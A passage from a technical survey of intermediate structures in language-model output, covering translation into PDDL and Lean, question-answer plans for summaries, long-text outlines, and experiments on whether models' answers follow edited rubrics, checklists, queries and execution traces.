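Error rates depend heavily on how much the model has to translate. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on goals that video game testers had written informally. The models had to translate only the goal, and all six got more than 92% right, with the best at 96%. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4.1 mini write the objects and the starting state as well as the goal. With a worked example and up to two rounds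 of repair, 58.3% of its Planetarium problems passed every automatic check, including a review by the same model in a separate call, and 41.7% were equivalent to the reference. On problems with durations and quantities, 73.3% passed and 6.7% matched the reference, although a correct translation of these problems can differ from it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same general pattern.

The most careful measurement comes from *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), in which an agent based on GPT-5.2 translated 227 textbook mathematics statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well formed, but two model judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed that most of this gap was due to real errors, which affected 23.8% of all the statements. One of the mistranslated statements concerned a set of matrices closed under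 products and inverses. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the translation also covered the set containing only the zero matrix, for which the theorem is false.

Repair can make the problem worse. Giving GPT-5.2 Lean's error messages raised the number of accepted translations from 45 to 127, but also raised the number that were well formed but rejected from 9 to 76. A model that revises until the checker reports no errors may produce a valid statement that means something different from the original.

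Newer models do much better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced well-formed translations for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements. The judge rejected 54 of these translations, and a closer review by two other model runs attributed only 4 of those rejections to translation errors. The true error rate could be higher, because Opus 5.5 took part in that review and nobody reviewed the translations the judge accepted. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training. Even so, translating textbook mathematics no longer seems to be the weak point it was a year ago.

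### Catching a bad translation

The easiest check is to ask another model whether the translation matches the request, but this isn't very dependable. Rosa and colleagues found that their model critic agreed with manual judgments on 13 of 24 outputs. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) rechecked a set of translations by hand and found 67% correct, far below the score a model judge had given them.

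Judges also become less useful as translators improve. Suppose a fraction e of translations is wrong, and the judge rejects a fraction f of the right ones and accepts a fraction m of the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues give the share of rejections that are real errors as

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f].

If f and m are both 10% and 30% of translations are wrong, 79% of the judge's rejections are real errors. If only 1% of translations are wrong, just 8% of the rejections are real errors, and anyone who follows them up will spend most of the time on false alarms.

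In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), a model translates a rule into logic, back into English, and then into logic again, and a solver tests whether the two logical versions are equivalent. Rules that failed the test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed. A rule would still pass if the model misread it the same way both times.

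*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) tests model-written programs that find the best use of limited resources, such as the cheapest way to meet an order. The software changes a number in the problem, solves it again and checks that the new answer is consistent with the change. For example, raising the budget can't make the best plan worse, and if nobody orders anything, a plan with no fixed costs should cost nothing. Programs that leave out a constraint or hard-code a number often fail these checks.

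When the role of each number was known, these tests raised no false alarms on 326 correct programs and caught 56.1% of the planted errors of the main kinds. They also caught 40.4% of the errors that left the best value unchanged, which a comparison of final answers cannot find. The tests can't detect a constraint that has no effect at the values they try. In practice, a model has to work out the role of each number from the text, and its mistakes cause false alarms. When Li and Hai examined the flags on programs that had given the right value, only about a quarter pointed to real faults.

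Their system also makes it hard for the model to hard-code the answer. The model's first pass lists the quantities in the request, and the second may refer to them only by name. The second pass can use plain numbers only for structural constants such as 0 and 1, so a line like `answer = 8` would fail before the program ran.

### Tasks that suit an interpreter

This method requires that the answer follow by rule from facts the model can write down, and that a program can apply those rules. Arithmetic, dates, scheduling and formal logic meet both conditions. Other tasks meet them only in part. For example, Gao and colleagues have the model count the vegetables in a list that also includes chairs and fridges. The model decides which items are vegetables when it writes the program, and the interpreter then adds up the numbers.

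For factual questions, the model can supply nearly all the information needed for the answer. To decide whether a pear would sink in water, it supplies both densities from memory and the solver compares them. This reliance on the model's memory is one reason for the poor StrategyQA result in the table. Another is Codex's trouble with Datalog syntax, which accounted for 29% of the errors that Lyu and colleagues examined. False facts can also lead to a correct yes-or-no answer. Asked whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, the model correctly answered yes, using a program in which Pakistan included Afghanistan and India.

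No solver can compute the right essay or summary from a formal statement of the request, so a language model has to write it. If the designers include the original request in the model's input at this last step, the model can bypass the intermediate structure here too and write directly from the request.

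## Question-and-answer plans for summaries

In summarisation, a plan can guide the wording but cannot determine it. *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint* (Narayan, Maynez and colleagues, 2022) introduced a plan that people can read without training. The plan, called a blueprint, is an ordered list of questions with short answers, which the model writes before the summary. The idea comes from Questions under Discussion, a linguistic theory that treats each statement in a text as the answer to an unspoken question.

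Take this made-up source passage:

> Arden built its stone bridge in 1821, after a flood swept away the wooden one. Traffic used the bridge until 1974, when engineers found cracks in the central arch. Only pedestrians may cross it now.

A plan with three question-answer pairs might be:

1. When did Arden build its stone bridge? 1821
2. What swept away the wooden bridge? A flood
3. Who may cross the stone bridge now? Only pedestrians

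From this plan, the model writes: "Arden built its stone bridge in 1821, after a flood swept away the wooden one. Only pedestrians may cross it now." If the user deletes the second pair, the new summary should be: "Arden built its stone bridge in 1821. Only pedestrians may cross it now."

A summary can depart from its plan, for example by still mentioning the flood after the user has deleted that pair. It can also follow its plan and be wrong, as it would if the first pair gave 1974 as the year of construction. Comparing the summary with the plan would reveal the mention of the flood, but only comparing it with the source would reveal the wrong year. A departure can even improve the summary, if the plan gives 1974 and the model writes the correct year, 1821.

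### Making plans from finished summaries

Summarisation datasets contain source documents and reference summaries but no plans. Narayan and colleagues therefore worked backwards from each reference summary, much as Wang and colleagues derived a grammar from a finished program. One summary explains that Shelby American built the Shelby Mustang, a fast version of the Ford Mustang, from 1965 to 1968, that Ford built it in 1969 and 1970, and that Ford revived the name after launching a new Mustang in 2005. The software turns it into a plan as follows:

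1. It picks out names and noun phrases as possible answers, and a model writes a question for each. This gives 18 pairs.
2. It drops any pair whose question leads to a different answer. One question asked for the last year in which Shelby American built the car and came with the answer 1970, but the right answer is 1968. Sixteen pairs remain.
3. It splits the summary into short statements and keeps the pair whose answer comes last in each, because new information usually comes at the end. Six pairs remain.
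4. It keeps the pairs that share the most words with the summary and drops those that add nothing new. Four pairs remain, and the software puts them in the order of their answers in the summary.

The summary includes the fact that the car is a version of the Ford Mustang, but the finished plan leaves it out. Training examples like this one probably teach the model that a summary may contain more than its plan.

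### Planning all at once or sentence by sentence

Write d for the source documents, b for the plan and s for the summary. Narayan and colleagues considered having the model write the summary from the plan alone, with probability P(s | b). That would have closed the direct route, but the plan would then have had to be accurate and complete. They left the source in the model's input instead:

P(b, s | d) = P(b | d) × P(s | b, d)

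They fine-tuned LongT5, a model with 3 billion parameters, in three main versions:

- The end-to-end model writes the whole plan and then the whole summary. On average, this more than triples the length of its output.
- The multi-task model writes only the answers and then the summary. It writes the matching questions in a separate run, so the questions a user sees had no influence on the summary.
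- The iterative model plans one sentence, writes it, and then plans the next. It has access to the source and the sentences so far, but not to its earlier plans.

A fourth, two-stage system used one model to write the plan and another to write the summary from the plan and the source.

The researchers tested these systems on AQuaMuSe (answers to search queries, based on web pages), WikiCatSum (openings of Wikipedia articles) and SummScreen-FD (summaries of television episodes, based on transcripts). To measure grounding ("grounded" in the table), they had a question-answering model answer the plan's questions from the summary, then scored how well its answers matched the plan's. To measure factuality ("supported" in the table), they calculated the percentage of summary sentences that a classifier judged to follow from the source.

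| Model | AQuaMuSe grounded | AQuaMuSe supported | WikiCatSum grounded | WikiCatSum supported | SummScreen grounded | SummScreen supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | – | 82.5 | – | 56.1 | – | 8.4 |
| Two-stage | 64.2 | 61.4 | 79.5 | 49.7 | 54.2 | 1.2 |
| End-to-end | 69.5 | 83.6 | 82.9 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 8.5 |
| Multi-task | 52.0 | 83.4 | 62.1 | 52.1 | 21.2 | 9.6 |
| Iterative | 69.4 | 84.8 | 80.4 | 64.4 | 70.8 | 20.8 |

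The iterative model was the most factual on all three datasets, though its lead on AQuaMuSe was small. On WikiCatSum, the two-stage system's summaries stuck closely to their plans, but the source supported only half of their sentences. Narayan and colleagues blame the poor quality of the plans.

Every model scores low on television episodes, possibly in part because of the classifier. It compares each summary sentence with separate pieces of the long transcript and uses the piece that supports the sentence best, so a true sentence that combines two distant scenes can get a low score.

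Human judges also compared summaries with their plans. On television episodes, 12.0% of the iterative model's question-answer pairs were missing from the summary, compared with 26.6% for the end-to-end model and 63.0% for the multi-task model. On the other two datasets, between 2% and 6.3% of the pairs were missing for the iterative and end-to-end models.

People did not prefer the iterative model's summaries, even though they were more factual. On AQuaMuSe, judges ranked its summary best 30% of the time, compared with 49% for the model without plans. On television episodes, the two models did about equally well.

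### Filtering and shortening the plan

To test whether changing the plan changes the summary, Narayan and colleagues automatically removed every question-answer pair whose question the source could not answer and had the model write the summary again. For the iterative model, the share of supported sentences rose from 64.4% to 66.6% on WikiCatSum and from 20.8% to 24.1% on television episodes. The summaries also became slightly less similar to the reference summaries, as expected when the model leaves things out.

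In another test, they limited the iterative model to one question-and-answer pair per sentence, without checking whether the pairs were true. This raised the share of supported sentences in summaries of television episodes to 24.8%. Part of the filter's benefit may therefore come from simplifying the summaries rather than removing false pairs.

The researchers tested hand edits to the plans only in examples, which also show the limits of the plan's control. In one example, the user's question was where in the world people practise Hinduism. The model wrote a plan of nine question-and-answer pairs and a summary of several sentences. Deleting most of the plan shortened the summary to a single sentence, which said that people widely practise Hinduism in the Indian subcontinent. This is the most important fact because it answers the user's question, but it appears in none of the nine pairs, so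 the model must have taken it from somewhere other than the plan.

Another example is a plan for an article about the writer Abraham Verghese. One pair asks which country Verghese's parents came from and answers "India", and the model wrote that they were teachers from Kerala, India. Another pair asks what year his novel *Cutting for Stone* won the Man Booker Prize and answers "2007", and the model wrote that it won that year. The novel came out in 2009 and never won the prize. Because the false claim is in the question, a user would have to delete the whole pair rather than correct the year.

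Deleting a question-and-answer pair may also fail to remove a fact if another pair repeats it. Judges considered 81.7% of the iterative model's pairs for television episodes redundant, probably in part because the model has no access to its earlier plans.

### Editing plans in Text-Blueprint

*Text-Blueprint* (Huot, Maynez and colleagues, 2023) turned the method into a web application. The user types a query, the system finds relevant web pages, and the screen shows a summary next to its plan. With the end-to-end model, the user can click on pairs to remove them and then generate a new summary.

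For the query "Why is the sky blue?", the first question-and-answer pair in the plan was wrong. An automatic filter would probably have kept it, because it read well and its answer appeared in the source documents. When the user left the pair out, the error disappeared from the summary. The user could also choose whether the summary should explain orange sunsets.

Users can also type in their own questions, but they can't be expected to know the answers. Huot and colleagues therefore trained a separate model whose plans contain only questions. For the query "What is the Titanic known for?", adding questions to the plan produced a summary with information that the first version lacked. These plans are easier to write, but without answers, they don't let users check facts before reading the summary.

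Huot and colleagues report no tests with users and left the measurement of human edits to future work. Their examples show that an edit can have the intended effect, but not how often it does. Later user studies of plan editing have examined whether people notice the wrong pair.

### Plans with citations

*Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations* (Fierro, Amplayo and colleagues, 2024) used plans made of questions to help a model cite its sources. The model receives a query and ten passages, writes a list of questions, and then writes a summary that cites passages by number. In one version, the model makes up the questions. In the other, software generates questions that each passage can answer, and the model copies some of them into its plan, so every question can be traced to a passage.

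The table compares the two versions with a model that cites passages but has no plan. The first two columns give the percentage of cited sentences that the cited passages fully support, according to a classifier and to human judges. The third measures overlap with the reference summary.

| Plan | Supported (classifier) | Supported (judges) | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6 | 46.9 | 63.7 |
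| Questions made up by the model | 74.2 | 49.4 | 63.5 |
| Questions copied from the passages | 74.4 | 58.3 | 73.0 |

The judges looked at only 50 queries but found a clear advantage for copied questions. Even so, they found no support in the cited passages for 36.9% of that model's cited sentences. The classifier's scores may be too high because the same kind of classifier chose the citations in the training data.

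Another test by Fierro and colleagues shows that a text can drift from a sound plan. The model wrote no citations, and the researchers instead credited each sentence to the passage that its question came from. That passage could answer the question 98.2% of the time, but according to the classifier it supported the sentence only 63.8% of the time. Some of the sentences it didn't support may be true, because the model could have drawn on other passages.

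Good citations also don't guarantee good answers. On two other datasets, judges found full support for 88.1% of the cited sentences from the model with made-up questions, compared with 76.5% for an early 2023 version of ChatGPT. But across three datasets, the model's answers scored lower than ChatGPT's for correctness, at 17.3 against 24.4. Fierro and colleagues had trained their model to cite, while ChatGPT had only instructions and a few examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much the plan contributed.

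### Errors that start in the plan

Grenander, Varia and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts* that planning did not make summaries of stories more factual. They fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, on short stories and television transcripts. They tried question-answer plans, numbered lists of the main events, and a combination of the two.

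The automatic measures of factuality contradicted one another, so two of the researchers read five of the short stories and checked the summaries by hand. In the table, "followed" is the percentage of plan points that appear in the summary, "supported" is the percentage of the summary's claims that are true of the story, and "covered" is the percentage of the story's important events that the summary includes.

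| Plan | Followed | Supported | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.3 | 46.8 |
| Questions and answers | 70.0 | 68.0 | 36.8 |
| Events | 91.7 | 74.1 | 43.2 |
| Events with questions and answers | 97.8 | 71.3 | 37.7 |
| Events, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.8 | 84.6 | 74.2 |

The model followed the event plans closely, but the plans contained false claims about as often as the summaries did. Long plans also used up the space available for the summary, which is one reason for the low coverage.

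The last row shows a test with oracle plans, which Claude wrote from the reference summaries. Over 98% of the points in these plans were accurate. When the small model received them in place of its own event plans, the share of unsupported claims fell from 25.9% to 15.4%. This suggests that roughly two-fifths of the errors came from the plans and the rest arose during the writing. Grenander and colleagues noticed that the model would follow the plan for a while and then add invented material. These proportions are uncertain because the test used only five stories.

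The study conflicts with Narayan and colleagues' results less than it first appears to. Their end-to-end model, the closest equivalent, also gained almost nothing on television episodes (8.5% of sentences supported, against 8.4% without a plan). The large gain on those episodes came from planning one sentence at a time. Grenander and colleagues tried a similar method with event plans but dropped it after it scored poorly.

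Plans may work better for texts that state their facts outright. In *Explanatory Summarization with Discourse-Driven Planning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained the model Mistral to summarise scientific papers for general readers. The plans are questions that prompt an explanation, such as how the cerebellum uses feedback to time a sequence of movements. They report better summaries and fewer invented facts than with earlier methods, but warn that automatic checks can count a helpful explanation as an error when it isn't in the original paper.

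### Outlines for long texts

Following a plan is harder when the text runs to thousands of words. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026), most models tested on story writing came reasonably close to the required length and number of sections below about 10,000 tokens or 50 sections, but fell short beyond that. LongWriter, a small model trained for long texts, met the requirements up to 100,000 tokens. Counting sections doesn't show whether they contain the content specified in the outline.

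*LongEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models follow the content of a plan. The researchers reduced each section of human-written research papers, blog posts and Wikipedia articles to an outline of four or five sentences, then had models write the full text from these outlines. Another language model scored how well the text followed the outline. GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 87 out of 100 on papers, 83 on blog posts and 70 on Wikipedia articles.

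These scores overstate how closely the texts follow their outlines. To test the judge, Wu and colleagues replaced 90% of the sections in one model's papers with sections from other texts. The score fell only from 88 to 52, so a text that mostly doesn't follow its outline can still get more than half the maximum score.

They also compared writing a paper section by section with writing it in one go from the same outline. For GPT-4o, working in sections mainly made the text longer. The score for reaching the required length rose from 21 to 93, while the score for following the outline rose only from 82 to 87.

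The newest measurements concern whole books. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) describe a 14-billion-parameter model their company trained on about 6,000 public-domain books. Given a request, the model writes a short preview of the book, then a plan for the whole book, then plans and text for the chapters. Constrained decoding keeps these parts in the right order.

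The researchers rated from 1 to 7 how well each stage followed the one before, then converted the ratings to percentages, so 50% is the middle of the scale and not half of the planned events. For original fiction, the preview scored 93.7% against the request, the book plan 54.2% against the preview, and the first chapter 39.2% against the book plan. For fan fiction, the scores were 86.0%, 28.1% and 31.1%. A first chapter doesn't need to use everything in a book plan, which may explain some of the drop from 54.2% to 39.2%. But much of what the user asked for was already missing from the book plan, so even a chapter that followed the plan perfectly would not restore it.

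Comparing each chapter with its own plan shows more clearly how well the text follows the plan. Chapter 1 scored 73.1%, chapter 2 scored 65.4%, and the last chapter tested scored 50.8%, with some chapters in between as low as 37.2%. Zierstek and colleagues consider this too low for reliable book-length writing. They attribute the first drop to the model planning chapter 1 directly from the book plan and writing it before planning the other chapters. They suggest that the later decline occurs because the plans have less influence as the text grows. The scores cover only this model, and larger general-purpose models may follow their plans more closely.

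## Editing rubrics, checklists, queries and execution traces

When a user deletes a question from a summary plan, many summaries would fit the shorter plan, so someone has to judge whether the model's summary does. Somov and colleagues avoided this problem in *Breaking the Chain* by choosing tasks in which a fixed rule determines the answer from the intermediate structure. In the chemistry grading example, switching one rubric statement from True to False should lower the grade by exactly one, which a program can check.

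Most rubrics come without such a rule. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes two travel plans that pass different criteria. With one set of weights the first plan wins by 0.70 to 0.30, and with another the second wins by the same margin. If nobody has fixed the weights, an edit to one criterion has no single correct effect on the verdict. Model judges pick a winner anyway, sometimes even when they have a rule that forbids it. In one test, a candidate could win only if it was no worse on any criterion and better on at least one. The judges made 577 picks that this rule did not support, and made the same picks when the candidates' order was reversed. All 577 went to the candidate that passed more criteria, although the researchers had ruled out deciding by that count.

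### The four tasks

The chemistry data come from *Automated Long Answer Grading with RiceChem Dataset* (Sonkar, Ni and colleagues, 2024), which collected 1,264 student answers to four exam questions. Teaching assistants marked each answer against some of 27 rubric statements, such as "5th electron ionized from n=2 shell and has smaller radius". Each statement originally had its own point value, but Somov and colleagues count every True statement as one point and state this rule in their prompt.

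The fact-checking task uses 4,568 real claims from *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), which breaks each claim down into questions with answers from the web. In Somov and colleagues' version, the model receives a claim with its questions and explanations, marks each question yes or no, and then writes "Supported" or "Refuted".

In the third task, the model checks a statement against a table. *TabFact* (2019), the source of the data, already treated this as a matter of turning statements into programs. The model has to write a query in a small formal language and then give the result of running it. For the claim that three of the listed players are Spanish, the query might be:

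```
eq{count{filter_eq{all_rows; Country; Spain}}; 3}=True
```

The last task comes from *CRUXEval* (2024), a benchmark in which a model predicts what a short Python function will return. Here the model must first write an execution trace, a list of every variable's value at each line. One example from *Breaking the Chain* is:

```
def f(x):
    y = x + 1
    return y * 2
```

For the call `f(3)`, the trace records that x is 3 and then that y is 4, and the answer is 8.

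The fixed rule suits chemistry grading better than fact-checking. Schlichtkrull and colleagues' original data has four possible verdicts, including one for conflicting evidence, and only 17% of its answers are a plain yes or no. Its written justifications may also go beyond the evidence. For example, if a claim is that vaccination reached 50% by February 1, and the evidence shows 33% on January 31, a fact-checker can reason that such a jump in one day is unlikely. Somov and colleagues reduced this data to a list of yes and no answers and two verdicts. Their written instructions say to base the verdict on the list but don't explain how, so the model has to infer the rule from the worked examples in the prompt.

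The rule for code has a different weakness. A trace that ends with y = 4 doesn't contain the answer 8, because the function's last line doubles y, so the model needs the code as well as the trace.

### Spoiling a right structure and repairing a wrong one

The experiment has the same steps in every task:

1. The model writes the structure and the answer.
2. The researchers compare the structure with the reference. If it is right, they change a single value so that it becomes wrong (a counterfactual edit). If it is wrong, they replace it with the reference version (a corrective edit).
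3. A program applies the fixed rule to the edited structure, which gives the expected answer.
4. The model gets the same task again, with the edited structure in place of its own, and writes only the answer.

In the code example, the counterfactual edit changes y from 4 to 7, so the expected answer becomes 14, although the function would actually return 8. In a corrective example, a function converts "hi" to upper case and adds an exclamation mark. The model's trace leaves the text in lower case, and the model answers "hi!". When the trace is corrected, the model should answer "HI!".

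Write m for the model's own structure, m* for the edited one, y and y* for the answers that the model gives with each, and C for the fixed rule. The two main scores are

agreement before = share of cases in which y = C(m)

agreement in both = share of cases in which y = C(m) and y* = C(m*).

The table works through four students. The first two rows are the grading examples described earlier, and the last two are made up.

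| Student | Statements marked True | Grade | True after the edit | New grade | Agrees before | Agrees after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 | no | yes |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | yes | no |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | yes | yes |

Agreement before the edit is 3/4, or 0.75, and agreement both before and after it is 2/4, or 0.5. The gap of 0.25 comes entirely from student 3, whose grade matched the rubric until the rubric changed. Student 2 doesn't add to the gap but still lowers the second score, because the model miscounted before the edit, even though it followed the correction completely.

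None of these scores measures whether the grade is right, since a model can mark every statement wrongly and still get full agreement by counting the marks correctly.

### How often the answer followed the edit

Somov and colleagues tested twelve open models from the Qwen, Llama, Falcon and Gemma families, with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. The table shows five of these models. For each task, "before" is agreement before the edit, and "both" is agreement both before and after it.

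| Model | Grading: before | Grading: both | Fact-checking: before | Fact-checking: both | Tables: before | Tables: both | Code: before | Code: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Falcon-3 7B | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
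| Qwen-3 8B | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.15 |

On fact-checking, the mean falls from 0.70 to 0.46, or from about 0.72 to 0.49 if we leave out the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. On grading, the mean for all twelve models falls from 0.63 to 0.46.

Dividing the second score by the first gives the share of initially consistent answers that also followed the edit. This share is 74% for Qwen-3 4B on grading, 43% for Qwen-3 8B on fact-checking, and only 20% for the largest Qwen model on code. It is often more informative than the gap between the scores, which can't be large when the first score is small. Llama-3.2 3B, for example, has no gap on tables because it scored zero both times.

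The models probably scored low on tables more because they failed to write usable output than because they ignored edits. Even when it didn't have to write a query, Qwen-3 1.7B answered only 11% of these true-or-false questions correctly. Guessing would have scored far higher, so most of its outputs must have been unusable. Several models also agreed with the edited query more often than with their own (0.49 versus 0.28 for Qwen-3 8B). The researchers' queries were well formed, but the models' own may not have been. Each query also has to end in "=True" or "=False", so the models may have copied that value instead of working out the result.

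The largest Qwen model's result on fact-checking also looks like a formatting failure. Its accuracy was 40% with two possible verdicts, and dropped to zero when the researchers strengthened the instructions. Its collapse on code is harder to explain by formatting, because it got 71% of the original answers right.

Random guessing also scores differently on each task. In fact-checking, a coin toss between two verdicts would agree with the checklist half the time before an edit and half the time after it, so it would agree both times in a quarter of cases and score 0.25. Guessing a grade from 0 to 8 would score much lower, and guessing a function's return value would almost never work. A score of 0.3 on fact-checking is therefore weaker evidence that the model follows the intermediate structure than the same score on code.

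### Larger models

Larger models were mostly better at following an edited chemistry rubric. In the Qwen family, agreement rose from 0.17 for the smallest model to 0.75 for the 32-billion-parameter model, though not steadily. The smallest models often added up the eight marks incorrectly, even for rubrics they had just filled in.

On code, the larger models were better at predicting the output but worse at following an edited trace. The largest Qwen model's predictions were consistent with its own trace 74% of the time, but with an edited trace only 16% of the time. For Falcon-3 3B, the rates were 42% and 41%.

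Somov and colleagues suggest that strong code models bypass the trace. A model that can work out a short function's output from the code alone has little need for the intermediate values, so it can ignore a trace that gives y = 7 when the code makes y equal 4. Training can strengthen this ability. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding Python traces to the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model raised its output prediction on the 800 CRUXEval functions from 44.6% to 73.9%. The experiment did not test edited traces, so it is unclear whether such training also makes models more likely to ignore an edit.

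Fact-checking results show no clear trend with model size. Agreement in both was 0.60 for the smallest Qwen model, 0.31 for the 8B model and 0.50 for the 32B model. Somov and colleagues think that models use their own world knowledge to judge these claims and tend not to change a verdict once they have reached it. Qwen-3 8B gave the verdict implied by the edited checklist 41% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, so confusion about the rule is unlikely to be the only cause.

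### Why repairs fail more often

Counterfactual edits generally disrupted right answers more readily than corrective edits fixed wrong ones. This is a problem for correcting a model through an intermediate structure, because users would normally be trying to fix wrong answers.

Part of the difference probably comes from how the experiment assigns the edits. A model receives a counterfactual edit only when it got the structure right, which tends to happen in easier cases. Each counterfactual edit also changes just one value, so the model may only have to move a grade from 7 to 6. Corrective edits go to cases where the model got the structure wrong, and they may change several values. In the second student's case, the correction switched two statements from True to False, and the grade had to move from 6 to 2.

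The request stays the same in both cases. If the model misread a student's answer the first time, it will probably misread it again, so the direct route will give the old grade even though the rubric is now correct. With a counterfactual edit, the researchers have just shown that the model can derive an answer from a structure in that case.

The asymmetry also counts against the charitable explanation that models ignore edits mainly because the edits are false. If so, corrections should succeed more often than counterfactual edits, since they make the structure match the evidence again. But the corrections fall on harder cases, so the two success rates aren't directly comparable. A stricter test would apply both kinds of edit to the same student's answer.

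### Letting a tool apply the rule

Somov and colleagues tried three ways to make answers follow edits. In the first, the model calls a tool after the rubric instead of giving the answer itself. It passes the tool a list of True and False values, and the tool adds them up. For table questions, the model passes the whole query and the tool runs it. This is close to having an interpreter run a program, except that the model still has to copy the structure into the call, and could send its original version instead of the edited one.

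It rarely did so in the reported results, which cover eight of the smaller models on three tasks. Most of the gaps were below 0.03. No model had a gap above 0.03 on fact-checking or above 0.04 on tables. On grading, the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had gaps of at most 0.02, but Gemma-2 2B still had a gap of 0.26 and Falcon-3 3B one of 0.18, apparently because they had trouble writing the call.

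The size of the improvement is less certain because *Breaking the Chain* gives inconsistent starting points. It reports Qwen-3 1.7B's original gap on fact-checking as 0.62 when discussing the tool, but the gap calculated from its model-by-model scores is 0.17.

Somov and colleagues conclude that the models fail mostly because they have difficulty applying the rule, and less because they bypass the structure. This fits the chemistry task fairly well. Across the twelve models, the grade matched the model's own rubric 63% of the time and the edited rubric 58% of the time, so most of the failures were present before any edit. The researchers had also turned off the models' reasoning mode and allowed only the grade after the rubric, so a model had to count the marks without writing a running total. Banerjee and colleagues showed that this kind of restriction can limit what any model can work out.

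That explanation doesn't fit the code task. Doubling 7 is no harder than doubling 4, yet the largest Qwen model fell from 0.74 to 0.16. The researchers' suggestion that strong code models bypass the trace explains this result better.

The tool test can't settle the matter either, because it changes the model's task. Copying eight values from a few lines above is easy, and nothing in the student's answer suggests a total at that point. The test shows that models will pass on an edited structure, but not that they would have used it if they had made the decision themselves. To isolate the computing problem, the researchers could have given the model the edited rubric without the student's answer. If the model then counted correctly but reverted to its old grade when the answer was restored, it would be taking the direct route.

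This dispute matters little to a user who just wants edits to take effect, since the tool works either way. But the tool has a drawback. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over the twelve models.

| Task | Model writes structure and answer | Tool computes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grading | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Fact-checking | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Tables | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Code | 0.40 | 0.30 |

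A model that writes a faulty query can still answer correctly by ignoring it, but a tool runs the query as written. Falcon-3 7B answered 86% of the table questions correctly with no query, 56% when it had to write one first, and 20% when a tool ran the query. Malformed tool calls may account for some of the drop. On fact-checking, writing the checklist alone lowered mean accuracy from 0.82 to 0.61 across the eleven models with both figures, which suggests that a list of yes and no answers omits much of what the models need to reach a verdict.

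### Telling the model to obey

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that the structure takes priority. The ordinary prompt doesn't mention that someone might have edited the model's work. Somov and colleagues added a notice that the structure might come from an outside intervention and that the model should prefer it to the original material if the two conflict. A stronger version describes the structure as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", even against common sense, and adds that only following it matters.

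They conclude that the notices barely help. For the eight smaller models on grading, the mean score for agreement in both rose from 0.34 to 0.36 with the first notice, and the stronger one added nothing. Qwen-3 8B rose from 0.52 to 0.63 under the stronger notice, while Llama-3.1 8B fell from 0.27 to 0.17.

The results for larger models on fact-checking are more encouraging than that conclusion suggests:

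| Model | Ordinary prompt | Notice | Stronger notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Falcon-3 7B | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

For the last three models, the stronger notice added 16 to 26 points. The notice only changes which source the model should trust, without explaining the rule or making it easier to apply, so a good part of these models' gap on fact-checking was probably not computational.

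On code, the stronger notice barely changed the largest Qwen model's score, which was 0.15 with the ordinary prompt and 0.14 with the notice. Instructions are therefore an unreliable remedy. They can help a lot, do nothing or do harm, so a user has to test them on the particular model and task.

### Training the model to follow its structure

The third remedy changes the model itself. Somov and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair, training tries to reduce

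loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(good) / P(bad)) − log(P₀(good) / P₀(bad))]).

Here P is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, P₀ is the original model's probability for that answer, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The constant β, set to 0.1, controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls as the model favours the good answer more strongly than the original did.

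The table shows Qwen-3 8B before and after this training.

| Task | Right answers: original | Right answers: trained | Agreement before edit: original | Agreement before edit: trained | Agreement in both: original | Agreement in both: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Fact-checking | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Tables | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
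| Code | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

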